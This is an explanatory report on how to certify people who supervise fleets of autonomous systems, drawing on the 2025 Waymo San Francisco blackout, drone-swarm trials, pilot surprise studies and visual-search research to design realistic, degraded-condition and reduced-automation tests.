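Suppose a power cut triples the requests from the 40 cars. The agent gets 60 requests an hour and can answer 40, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After an hour, half the fleet is waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 30 minutes. The growth would slow somewhat, but only because cars already stuck send no new requests. When the power returns, the agent needs another hour to clear the queue.

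A daily average would almost completely hide this. If the rest of the day was normal, the cars would have generated 13 hours of work in 24, which is a busy share of 54%. An employer who planned staffing from that figure would see no problem.

The calculations before the power cut assumed that each car's requests were independent of the others'. That assumption fails in a common-cause failure, and sharing agents then helps only if some cars in the pool are unaffected. Two agents with 80 cars in the blacked-out city would fall behind by 40 requests an hour. If ten agents shared 400 cars across several cities, and the power cut affected 80 of them, the agents would get 280 requests an hour and could answer 400, so they would keep up while being busy 70% of the time.

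### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how this affected the remote staff who assist its driverless cars. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

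Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages. With a larger fleet and a larger blackout, many cars sent requests within a short time. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company does not say how many requests arrived or how many agents were on duty, so outsiders cannot work out how far short its capacity fell.

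The delays also affected emergency services. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later city hearing, at least three Waymo cars got in their way, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. Answering the hotline was a second task competing for staff time during the surge, and a specification that covered only requests from cars would miss it.

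Better-trained agents might have answered a little faster, but no test of individuals could have made up for a large shortage of staff. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 study of waiting times, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

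A personal certificate can still cover part of what the event demanded. Supervisors should be able to recognise when the queue is growing faster than they can clear it, report this early, and deal with the most harmful problems first. Taking requests in order of arrival can be wrong. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. Where software sets the order, as at Waymo, the certifier must test it too.

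If a test sends 60 requests an hour to candidates who can each answer 40, all of them will leave some unanswered. A fair pass criterion is therefore based on which requests they leave and how soon they call for help.

### Sudden changes in number

A supervisor's workload can also jump when a colleague goes home or a batch of new systems starts up. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on such jumps with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

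In the experiment with 16 people, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. These small changes made little difference to accuracy. People tended to report a higher workload after a decrease than when the number had stayed the same, as if the effort of the previous clip had carried over. The other 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Accuracy was lower after the number jumped by eight than at the same number without a jump, and it rose after the number dropped by eight.

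The task is very different from real supervision. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often flag a missing drone, and a seven-second clip can't show how someone performs in the third hour of a shift. The study had too few people to measure how much harm sudden changes do, but the pattern is a reason to test for them. If the pattern holds in real work, a candidate who copes with 24 drones throughout a test may do worse when the number rises from 12 to 24 partway through. A certificate for a job where that happens should be based on a test that includes such a jump. Hunt and colleagues also consider it impractical to set one manageable number for all swarms, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the drones.

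### One commander and a hundred robots

The boldest claim about what one person can supervise comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns on US Army bases. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

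The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and ordered groups of robots to do tasks such as surveying a building. Software could choose which robots to send, and the robots planned their own routes. On 16 November, one commander had 91 real vehicles and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander went on to deploy 103 different vehicles.

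Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the overload threshold. The share was 16% during the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

The longest unbroken spell of overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened because the communications network between the commander and the swarm had been failing. The team was restarting its systems with only 30 simulated vehicles, about a third as many as the day before. One commander described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them himself. On one occasion, a wrong choice could have launched a real drone near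 the safety crew. A specification that gave the number of vehicles but left out the state of the network and the allocation software would have missed what made the job hard.

The trial is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm for an hour or more when most of the automation works, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary employee could supervise a hundred delivery drones. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface every week. The workload estimates also have a serious gap because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Adams and colleagues filled in the visual part of the workload from a model of a different task, although the job relied heavily on sight. Even an accurate estimate of low workload would not show that a supervisor was performing well, since a supervisor can feel calm because they have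 not noticed that anything is wrong.

The commander also had plenty of help from people who watched for danger in the field, changed batteries, ran the system that passed orders to the vehicles, and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided the human work into five roles, including an operator, an engineer who looked after the health of the swarm, and field staff. That team's commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. Counting only the commander of a hundred robots gives a ratio of 1 to 100, but counting everyone needed to keep the robots working would give far fewer robots per person.

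### Why a staffing ratio does not measure a person

Companies often describe supervision by the ratio of vehicles to staff, and China regulates it that way. Waymo's figure of about 43 cars per agent on duty shows how the company staffs its service but does not measure what any agent can do.

The ratio of cars to agents can also change while the agents stay the same. If a software update halves the number of help requests each car sends, the company could double the number of cars per agent without any agent becoming more capable. The remaining requests might be harder and take longer, because updates tend to remove the easy ones first. A company that moves into a city with worse weather may need to give the same agents fewer cars each.

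An on-request supervisor's workload depends on requests, so the specification should state requests per hour. A test can reproduce that rate exactly, and the result stays meaningful if the fleet grows but the rate per agent does not, as long as the kinds of request stay the same. For continuous monitoring, the specification must include the number of systems, because each one needs some attention even when nothing is wrong with it. The speed of each system also matters, since Sumner would have had a different job with the same number of slower coding agents.

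### A sample scope statement

The certificate should carry a short statement of its scope, so that an employer, an inspector or the holder can compare it with the shift actually worked. For an imaginary robotaxi company, with invented numbers, it might read:

> The holder may answer remote-assistance requests from Model A robotaxis running driving software version 8, using console version 3, at an average of up to 20 requests an hour. The test covered dark traffic signals, blocked lanes, school buses, emergency vehicles, unsafe plans proposed by the car, and frozen camera images. The holder had to answer urgent requests within 15 seconds after they appeared on the console, and all others within 2 minutes. The test included 30 minutes in which requests rose without warning to 60 an hour. During that period, the holder had to report the overload within 2 minutes and give priority to cars that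 were blocking emergency services, but did not have to clear the queue. This certificate does not cover driving a car remotely, noticing faults in cars that have not asked for help, or any other vehicle, console or software version.

During those 30 minutes, 30 requests arrive and the holder has time for about 20, so the statement covers sensible priorities and an early warning, but not whether one person can get a fleet through a blackout. The employer has to show separately that the fleet can get through one, by stating how many agents it can call in and how quickly they can start.

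A certificate for someone who monitors coding agents would instead need to list the number of agents running at once, roughly how much they produce in an hour, the kinds of silent failure planted in the test, and how long the holder had to find them before the code reached users. It would include a rate of requests only if the agents also stop to ask for approval.

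## Building scenarios with degraded conditions

Once the specification lists the failures a certificate should cover, the certifier has to stage them. The certifier must choose cases from incident and hazard records, set how often they appear, hide when they will occur, and surround them with normal work. Frequency and concealment matter because people catch many more failures when they expect them, so a test made of realistic failures can still produce inflated scores.

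Testing candidates while everything works would cost less, but the results might not apply when something fails. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Missy Cummings described a limited experiment in which supervising through a computer helped people in normal conditions but could slow them down in a simulated accident. Even then, they did no worse than with manual control.

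### Choosing the failures

The certifier can draw particular cases from the company's incident records and from hazard records, in which engineers list what could go wrong with a system as they design it. The hazard records matter because the worst failures may not have happened yet.

For each failure, the certifier estimates how often it occurs and how much harm follows if the supervisor misses it. Failures that are both common and harmful belong in every form of the test. Rare but very harmful ones can rotate between forms, so candidates have to prepare for all of them. Rare, harmless failures aren't worth the test time.

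No list of degraded conditions will be complete. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that "if-then" checklists will eventually fall short in aviation because an advanced aircraft can get into more states than anyone can list. They also expect surprises to become rarer and more varied as automation improves. A certifier can allow for this by writing several versions of each failure. For example, a candidate should be able to recognise outdated data in forms other than the frozen camera image from the training course.

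The certifier also has to check that a competent person could deal with each failure in time. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, compare the time before a hazard becomes an accident with the total time needed for a person to recognise it and act and for the machine to respond. They applied this comparison to ten rear-end crashes from a set of autonomous-vehicle accidents and concluded that no intervention could have prevented seven of them. Every candidate would fail a scenario like those seven, so the certifier could not use it to tell who is competent.

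Experienced supervisors should try each scenario first, without knowing what it contains. Sherry and Bashatah point out that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. Aircraft certification still uses an assumption that pilots react within three seconds, which they trace to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Like the test pilot, the person who wrote a scenario knows what is coming, so their beating the time limit is weak evidence that the limit is fair.

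### Six kinds of degraded condition

A test for continuous monitoring should include all six of the conditions below. The examples come from an imaginary drone delivery company.

| Condition | Example | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or delayed data | The map shows a drone where it was 40 seconds ago | Noticing that information is old, and not relying on it |
| Silent failure | A drone descends towards the wrong address and raises no alert | Finding a problem unprompted |
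| Common-cause failure | Radio interference makes eight drones ask for help together | Seeing that the alerts share a cause, and choosing which drone to deal with first |
| Plausible but wrong AI explanation | Software blames the wind for a failing motor | Checking an explanation against other evidence |
| Handover in mid-problem | A colleague goes off shift while a drone is stuck | Working out how a problem stands from an incomplete account |
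| Long uneventful spell | Nothing needs attention for 48 minutes, and then something does | Continuing to check when the checks find nothing |

Small choices can change what these scenarios measure. Delayed data should look current except for a detail such as the time of the last update, because a blank map is easy to notice. A long quiet period should end with a failure that triggers no alarm, because an alarm would alert even a candidate who had stopped looking.

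When the software gives a wrong explanation, the candidate must have some way to discover the error. If it attributes a problem to the wind, for example, the screen could show a motor temperature that wind would not explain. Without such evidence, only candidates who distrust the software for no reason would reject the explanation. The session also needs several correct explanations, or candidates will learn to reject them all.

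The handover may come from another person or from the AI system itself. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This finding comes from a review of research, not a count of accidents, but it is a reason to begin some tests in the middle of a problem. Most exercises start with everything in order and give the candidate time to settle in, but a supervisor arriving for a shift may not have that time.

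For on-request supervision, the certifier can give less weight to silent failures and quiet spells, but should still include a few silent failures, such as the frozen camera image.

### Concealing what will happen

Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists the emergencies as an aerodynamic stall (in which the wings lose lift), wind shear at low level, and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came in the form used in training. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in a form they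 had not met before. They also took longer to respond.

An examiner who tested only the familiar form would have given all 18 pilots full marks. But the experiment does not show how much of the difficulty came from surprise, because the unexpected emergencies also looked different from the ones in training. Casner and his co-authors also did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

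*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) came closer to isolating surprise. Twenty airline pilots, averaging nearly 7,000 flight hours, first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then met the same stall twice. One time, the experimenters said that a stall would come at a certain landmark. The other time, the pilot believed the stalls were over and the next part of the study concerned illusions of motion. Just before the landmark, the experimenters asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and the stall began while the pilot was looking away.

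Pilots are supposed to respond to a stall by pushing the nose down before they make any strong turning movement. Of the 20 pilots, 16 did this when they expected the stall and only six when they did not. Landman and colleagues also scored three other steps. Between nine and 11 pilots got each of these right when they expected the stall, compared with between three and six when they did not. When surprised, 14 pilots followed fewer steps, six followed the same number, and nobody followed more. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 seconds to 4.1, though some of that delay came from pilots looking away.

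Sixteen pilots would have passed a test of pushing the nose down first if the examiner had announced the stall. When the stall came without warning, at least ten of them failed to do this, even though all had practised it that day.

All 20 pilots recovered without coming near a critical safety limit, so this does not show that surprised pilots crash. Landman and colleagues also could not train them to full proficiency, and they allow that thorough training might make pilots resistant to surprise. A supervisor of drones often has minutes to respond, so two extra seconds may not matter. Getting the first step wrong seems more likely to carry over to drone supervision, and even a recent briefing may not prevent it. In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the stall recovery procedure from their briefing.

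Unpredictable practice appears to help. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and others, 20 airline pilots practised flying an unfamiliar aircraft with a failed engine or rudder. Half knew which fault was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The other half practised the same faults in mixed order, with varied timing and wind, and knew only that something would fail. On a single flight from a different airport, all 20 then lost most of the power in one engine and most of the rudder's effect. Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the other group.

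The two groups did about equally well with an unrelated surprise, a faulty airspeed reading. With ten people in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people have one general ability to handle surprises that a certifier could measure with any surprising event. It is safer to test each kind of failure listed on the certificate. The surprise test also came soon after about half an hour of practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

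*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes a study that used rare, unfamiliar or puzzling events to surprise pilots, and sudden, loud or threatening events to startle them. The researchers wrote more scenarios to surprise pilots than to startle them because they expected trouble surprising enough of them. Failures on a supervisor's console are seldom loud, so the certifier mostly needs puzzling events.

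A false cover story like the one about illusions of motion would work only until the first candidates described it to their colleagues. A company may also lose its staff's trust if it deceives them in a test that affects their jobs. The certifier can instead tell candidates truthfully that failures may come at any time, that some sessions contain none, and that the forms differ. Candidates then know how the test works but can't predict whether a failure is about to happen.

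### Rare errors are easier to miss

A candidate who does not know when a failure will come can still learn how often failures come, and this also affects what people notice. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

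In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets became more likely to answer that no target was present. Their ability to distinguish images with targets from images without them (d′) changed little. If a certifier's test contains far more errors than the job does, it may therefore give a roughly correct d′ but greatly overestimate the hit rate, which is usually what an employer wants to know.

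The rarity effect did not appear in every experiment. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that hasty key presses caused many of the misses. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then let people correct their answers on harder images resembling X-rayed luggage, and people still missed many rare targets. David Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect among medical experts when the share of chest images with an abnormality varied from 2% to 28%. But they measured how well the experts could tell normal from abnormal images, which can stay the same even when people become more reluctant to report an abnormality.

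The most relevant evidence comes from radiologists' ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added breast X-rays with known results to radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in those X-rays, compared with about 12% when radiologists read the same X-rays in a session where half showed cancer. A certifier who relied on that session would have underestimated the miss rate at work by more than half.

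All of these people examined one image at a time and gave an answer for each. A supervisor of 20 drones has to decide which drone to look at, and may never look at the one that is failing. A certifier therefore can't use the percentages to predict how many errors a drone supervisor will miss. They do show that trained people can miss errors in ordinary work that they catch in a test, simply because errors are more common in the test.

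### Reliable automation gets less attention

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied people who had to divide their attention, which is closer to a supervisor's job. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Automation monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. They caught about a third of these when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

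People who used automation of constant reliability did much worse, even when that reliability was low, so the result seems to depend on how consistent the reliability was, not just how high. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. There was no such difference when participants only had to watch the gauges, because then they caught nearly everything.

An earlier experiment found no lasting effect. Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone (1989) gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. People with the aid responded more slowly than people without it at the first failure, but not at the second. One likely explanation is that they had only one task and could give the screen their full attention. Another is that the first failure made them more watchful.

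In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. "Complacency" may be an unfair word, because someone with limited time who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be dividing their attention sensibly. They will still miss some failures, and a certification test has to measure how many, whatever the reason.

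A scenario for continuous monitoring should last well over 20 minutes and include competing work. A candidate who only watches for one fault may do very well in the test and still miss the same fault during a shift. The first silent failure in a session is especially informative because the candidate will probably be more alert for the second.

### The trouble with a realistic test

Suppose a silent failure occurs once every 50 hours of supervising a fleet. A two-hour test at that rate would contain no silent failure about 96% of the time. To give a candidate ten of them, the test would need to last about 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks.

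If the certifier puts all ten into one two-hour session, the test is affordable, but failures then occur 250 times as often as they do at work. Candidates soon learn that something is nearly always wrong and look for it. The session may still rank them in roughly the right order, since attentive people tend to find more failures than inattentive ones. But it can't reliably estimate what share of failures a candidate will catch during a quiet month.

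A longer session reduces the problem somewhat. If a candidate works a full eight-hour shift with four silent failures, the failures come 25 times as often as in real life. The certifier also sees how attention holds up late in the day, which no short test can show. But the result depends on one day, so a candidate who slept badly may get a misleadingly low score. Once the first failure appears, the candidate also knows that the shift includes failures.

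Pooling several short sessions gives the certifier more first failures. A candidate might do eight two-hour sessions over three months, of which two contain no silent failure, four contain one and two contain two. That gives eight silent failures in 16 hours, the same rate as in the eight-hour shift, but six of them are the first in their session, when the candidate does not know whether any will come. Pooling takes more organisation, and people may discuss the sessions between sittings. If the AI system changes during the three months, the certifier also has to decide whether the early results still count.

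Adding normal work helps where the job consists of separate cases. A reviewer of coding agents could see five seeded errors among 500 changes instead of 50. The test would be ten times as long, unless many of the correct changes take only seconds to approve. Adding normal work helps less when someone is watching a map of drones, because they have no fixed series of cases to answer.

No experiment provides a correction for the rarity effect that a drone company could apply to hit rates from a short test. The size of the effect varied with the task and with whether people could change their answers. It probably varies between people too, so a uniform correction would lower some candidates' hit rates too much and others' too little.

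The best compromise is probably to test different skills in separate sessions. Some failures produce an alert, such as a drone's request for help, so the candidate does not have to find them. A busy session can include many of these and still show how well the candidate handles them, provided the candidate does not know in advance when they will occur or what form they will take. Failures that produce no alert need to be tested in quiet sessions, with the results pooled over several days.

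The quiet session should not come straight after the busy one. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, helped people keep catching rare targets afterwards. Such bursts could be useful in training, but just before a test they would make candidates temporarily better than they will be at work. Even in pooled sessions, candidates know they are being watched, and only unannounced tests during ordinary work can avoid this.

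### Two hours with 20 delivery drones

The session below is one of several that a company might use for a supervisor of 20 delivery drones. It includes all six kinds of degraded condition, so it is busier than a real shift. Other sessions in the set would change the order, contain only one silent failure, or contain nothing wrong. The supervisor has a map, camera images and a software assistant that explains unusual behaviour, and can order any drone to hover, return or land. The drones complete about 90 deliveries during the two-hour session. All the details are invented.

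| Minute | What happens | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A colleague hands over the fleet and explains that drone 7 is hovering because a van is blocking its landing spot. The colleague forgets to mention that its battery is low. | Check the battery and send drone 7 home by minute 3. |
| 4–11 | Deliveries run normally. At minute 8, drone 5 asks which of two gardens to use. | Read the order and answer within two minutes. |
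| 12–20 | Drone 15 makes a wide detour around a school, as a temporary flight restriction requires. | Check the restriction and leave the drone alone. |
| 21–26 | Drone 3's position stops updating, although its status light stays green. | Notice the old time stamp within one minute, order drone 3 to hover over the backup radio link, and keep other drones away from its route. |
| 27–33 | Drone 16 slows down. The assistant correctly blames a headwind. | See that nearby drones have slowed too, and do nothing. |
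| 34–36 | Drone 11 keeps losing height. The assistant blames a gust, but nearby drones are steady and one of drone 11's motors is hot. | Reject the explanation and land drone 11 at the nearest safe site within two minutes. |
| 37–84 | No drone needs help. At minute 52, drone 18 flies slowly with a heavy parcel. At minute 71, drone 4 circles once before landing, as its flight plan says. | Keep checking the fleet, and leave both drones alone. |
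| 85–86 | Drone 14 starts to descend over a playground 80 metres from the address on its order. There is no alert. | Stop the descent within 45 seconds. |
| 87–99 | Deliveries run normally. At minute 94, a customer asks for a different landing spot. | Approve it if the camera shows that the spot is clear. |
| 100–102 | Radio interference in one district makes eight drones ask for help within 40 seconds. The sixth to ask is above a busy road and has two minutes of safe flight left. | Land that drone first, let the others hover, stop new flights into the district, and report the interference within two minutes. |
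| 103–105 | Drone 2, in another district, reports a loose parcel. | Treat it as a separate problem and land drone 2 away from people within two minutes. |
| 106–115 | The interference ends. Seven drones are ready to continue, but one no longer has enough battery to complete its delivery. | Check each drone before releasing it, and send that one home. |
| 116–120 | The candidate hands over to the next supervisor. | Explain what happened to drones 2, 3 and 11, and mention any other drone that still needs attention. |

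The assessor should record what the candidate looked at and did, as well as whether each drone ended up safe. A candidate who lands drone 11 only because they land every drone with an assistant's message has not shown that they can check an explanation. Landing drone 16 in the same session would reveal this habit. If a candidate leaves drone 7 hovering too long, the simulator should let its battery run down and continue the session, so that one early mistake does not spoil the rest of the evidence.

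Drone 14's failure is the session's best test of continuous monitoring, but it is only one event. Someone who catches half of all such failures has an even chance of catching this one. The long quiet spell before it gives the candidate's attention time to lapse, but they have already dealt with three problems that morning and may be more watchful than usual. The company would need results from the quieter sessions before claiming that this person notices silent failures.

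### Three ways to let a weak candidate pass

A candidate should fail the session above if they rarely look at drones that have not raised an alert, deal with alerts in the order they arrive, and order a drone to hover whenever in doubt. Fairly small changes to the design would let such a candidate pass.

If the briefing mentions that one drone will go to a wrong address towards the end, a candidate can ignore the addresses for 80 minutes, then check every one and catch the error. Their score sheet will look the same as that of someone who had been checking all along. Candidates may also pick up on unintentional cues, such as the silent failure always coming after a long quiet spell, or the assessor picking up a pen just before something goes wrong. The certifier can guard against this by varying the timing of failures and having software start them, so that the assessor does not know when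 they will come either.

The candidate's habit of taking alerts in order causes trouble only when several arrive together. If each drone takes 40 seconds to deal with, the candidate reaches the sixth one after three minutes and 20 seconds, too late for the drone above the road. If the same eight requests came five minutes apart, the candidate could handle every one in time without having to choose between them or work out whether drone 2's loose parcel was related to the interference. A test that presents failures one at a time can cover every failure in the specification without testing the hardest part of supervising many systems, which is handling failures that happen together.

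Finally, if the score counts only the failures that the candidate catches, the candidate can order every drone to hover for 30 seconds before it lands, which stops drone 14 even if nobody has checked its address. Over 90 deliveries, this adds 45 minutes of hovering, drains batteries and keeps drones above people's gardens for longer. At work, colleagues would soon stop taking this supervisor's warnings seriously. The assessor should therefore count every needless intervention, including those on drones 4, 15, 16 and 18, which behave oddly for good reasons. Without such drones, the session would reward the candidate for stopping every drone that looks odd.

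## Testing with automation reduced or removed

The software assistant in the two-hour drone session is sometimes wrong, but it never stops working. A reduced-automation test switches off some or all of the software that usually helps the supervisor, to find out what the supervisor can do without it. A high score with the software running is weak evidence of that ability, because the software may be doing the part of the job that the supervisor cannot do.

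### Switching off one kind of help at a time

A supervisor's software can help in four main ways. It can raise alerts, diagnose the cause of a problem, recommend an action, and carry the action out. If an examiner switches off all four together and the candidate fails, the examiner can't tell which one the candidate depended on. The examiner learns more by switching them off in turn, using a similar failure each time. The table shows how this might work when a delivery drone's motor begins to fail.

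| Help switched off | What the candidate must do alone | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Notice that the drone is losing height | The candidate looks only where the software points |
| Diagnosis | Work out that a motor is failing and that the wind is not to blame | The candidate does not know what to check, or how to read it |
| Recommended actions | Choose between landing nearby, hovering and flying home | The candidate relies on the software to weigh the risks |
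| Automatic control | Guide the drone to a landing site with basic commands | The candidate is out of practice with the controls |

A supervisor who struggles only when alerts are removed may need weeks of practice in scanning a fleet, whereas an afternoon with the controls may be enough for someone who struggles only without automatic control.

The four kinds of help overlap, so removing one can leave the same information available through another. If the examiner silences the alert but leaves a panel on the screen that reads "motor fault, drone 11", the panel works as an alert. To test whether the candidate notices a fault unaided, the examiner has to hide the diagnosis and the recommendation as well, at least until the candidate selects the drone. A recommendation to "land now, motor overheating" also reveals the diagnosis. Candidates learn from each round, so examiners should use different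 cases and vary the order in which they remove the help.

Whether to warn the candidate depends on how noticeable the breakdown would be. A supervisor would normally see at once that the assistant had gone offline, so the examiner can announce it. Alerts can stop without anybody knowing, so the examiner should switch them off without saying when.

The same approach suits other jobs. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with each request, so an examiner could withhold the plan and have the human agent draw one. When testing someone who supervises coding agents as Sumner did, the examiner could withhold the reviewing agents' comments on some of the changes.

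### Which reduced states make a fair test

A reduced-automation test is valid only if the supervisor could face the reduced state at work and could reasonably be expected to manage it. Many automated functions can't be removed in a valid test because no person was ever meant to take them over. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, point out that designers now automate some functions without expecting operators ever to perform them as the control system does. They also argue that plants still need people as the last line of defence when automation degrades or fails. On a drone, for example, no supervisor could adjust four rotors many times a second, but a supervisor may well have to choose a landing site when the route planner goes down.

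The certifier can therefore check whether each automated function could fail while the rest of the system keeps working and, if so, what the supervisor must do under the company's emergency plan. If the drones land themselves and the supervisor has no task under the plan, the certifier has no supervisor response to test.

Nobody can steer 40 vehicles by hand at once. In a valid test for a fleet of that size, the supervisor must rank the vehicles by urgency, bring most of them to a safe state with whatever simple commands still work, and control a few directly.

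Suppose the route planner fails with 40 drones in the air. Each drone can still hover on command or land at a site the supervisor picks.

- Three drones are above a motorway and have three minutes of battery left. Moving each one clear takes 40 seconds.
- Six have five minutes left. Picking a landing site for each takes 20 seconds.
- The other 31 are over open ground and have at least 20 minutes left.

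A good candidate takes ten seconds to order the whole fleet to hover, then moves the three drones off the motorway and has landed the six drones by four minutes and ten seconds, which leaves ample time for the rest. A candidate who starts with the six gets only one of the three off the motorway in time. The test therefore measures how well supervisors prioritise as well as how they handle individual drones, and they never have to fly more than one at once.

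Which test is fair depends on the job. Waymo's agents cannot drive the cars, so a steering test would test them on something they never do. Tesla's operators can drive the cars, so it is reasonable to test them on one car with the usual video delay. In rail signalling, even a fully manual test may be fair. *Impact of automation* describes an experiment with three levels of automation, and at the lowest level the signaller was responsible for the movement of all the trains.

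### What happens when the help disappears

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three co-authors combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it helped more with a step of the task, or if it extended to later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

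While the automation worked, people with more of it generally performed better, with an average correlation (tau) of 0.51 between the amount of automation and performance across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine experiments. People who had been using more automation did worse in five of those nine and better in one, and there was little or no relation in the other three. A company that upgrades its software may therefore find that its supervisors perform better in ordinary operation but cope less well with a breakdown.

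Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most where the software had gone from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments included this change, but only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, for which the tau was −0.90. This is a modest reason to prioritise tests without recommended actions.

These results are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Rankings do not show whether people did slightly or disastrously worse, and most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. A company therefore has good reason to test its supervisors on its own console, since an average of other laboratories' results cannot predict what share of failures they will catch.

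### Pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes something close to a reduced-automation test. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, flew a realistic simulator while researchers took away different systems at different times: the autopilot, the flight director (which shows the pilot what control movements to make), the flight computer that tracks the route, and the warnings of failed instruments.

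The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the automation. On the arrival, they missed seven of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot and flight director off and four of 48 with all the automation on, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. None of the 16 practised this older kind of navigation at work.

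The instrument failures are the most relevant to writing a supervisor's test. When an altimeter gave a false reading without a warning, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. An examiner who stopped the exercise as soon as the pilot mentioned a problem would have passed nearly everybody.

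Taking away more automation did not always make the task harder. During the abandoned landing, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they flew by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but two of 32 when they flew by hand without either aid. A certifier therefore can't assume that someone who passes with all the automation off will also cope with some of it on, and should test any partial state that is likely to occur.

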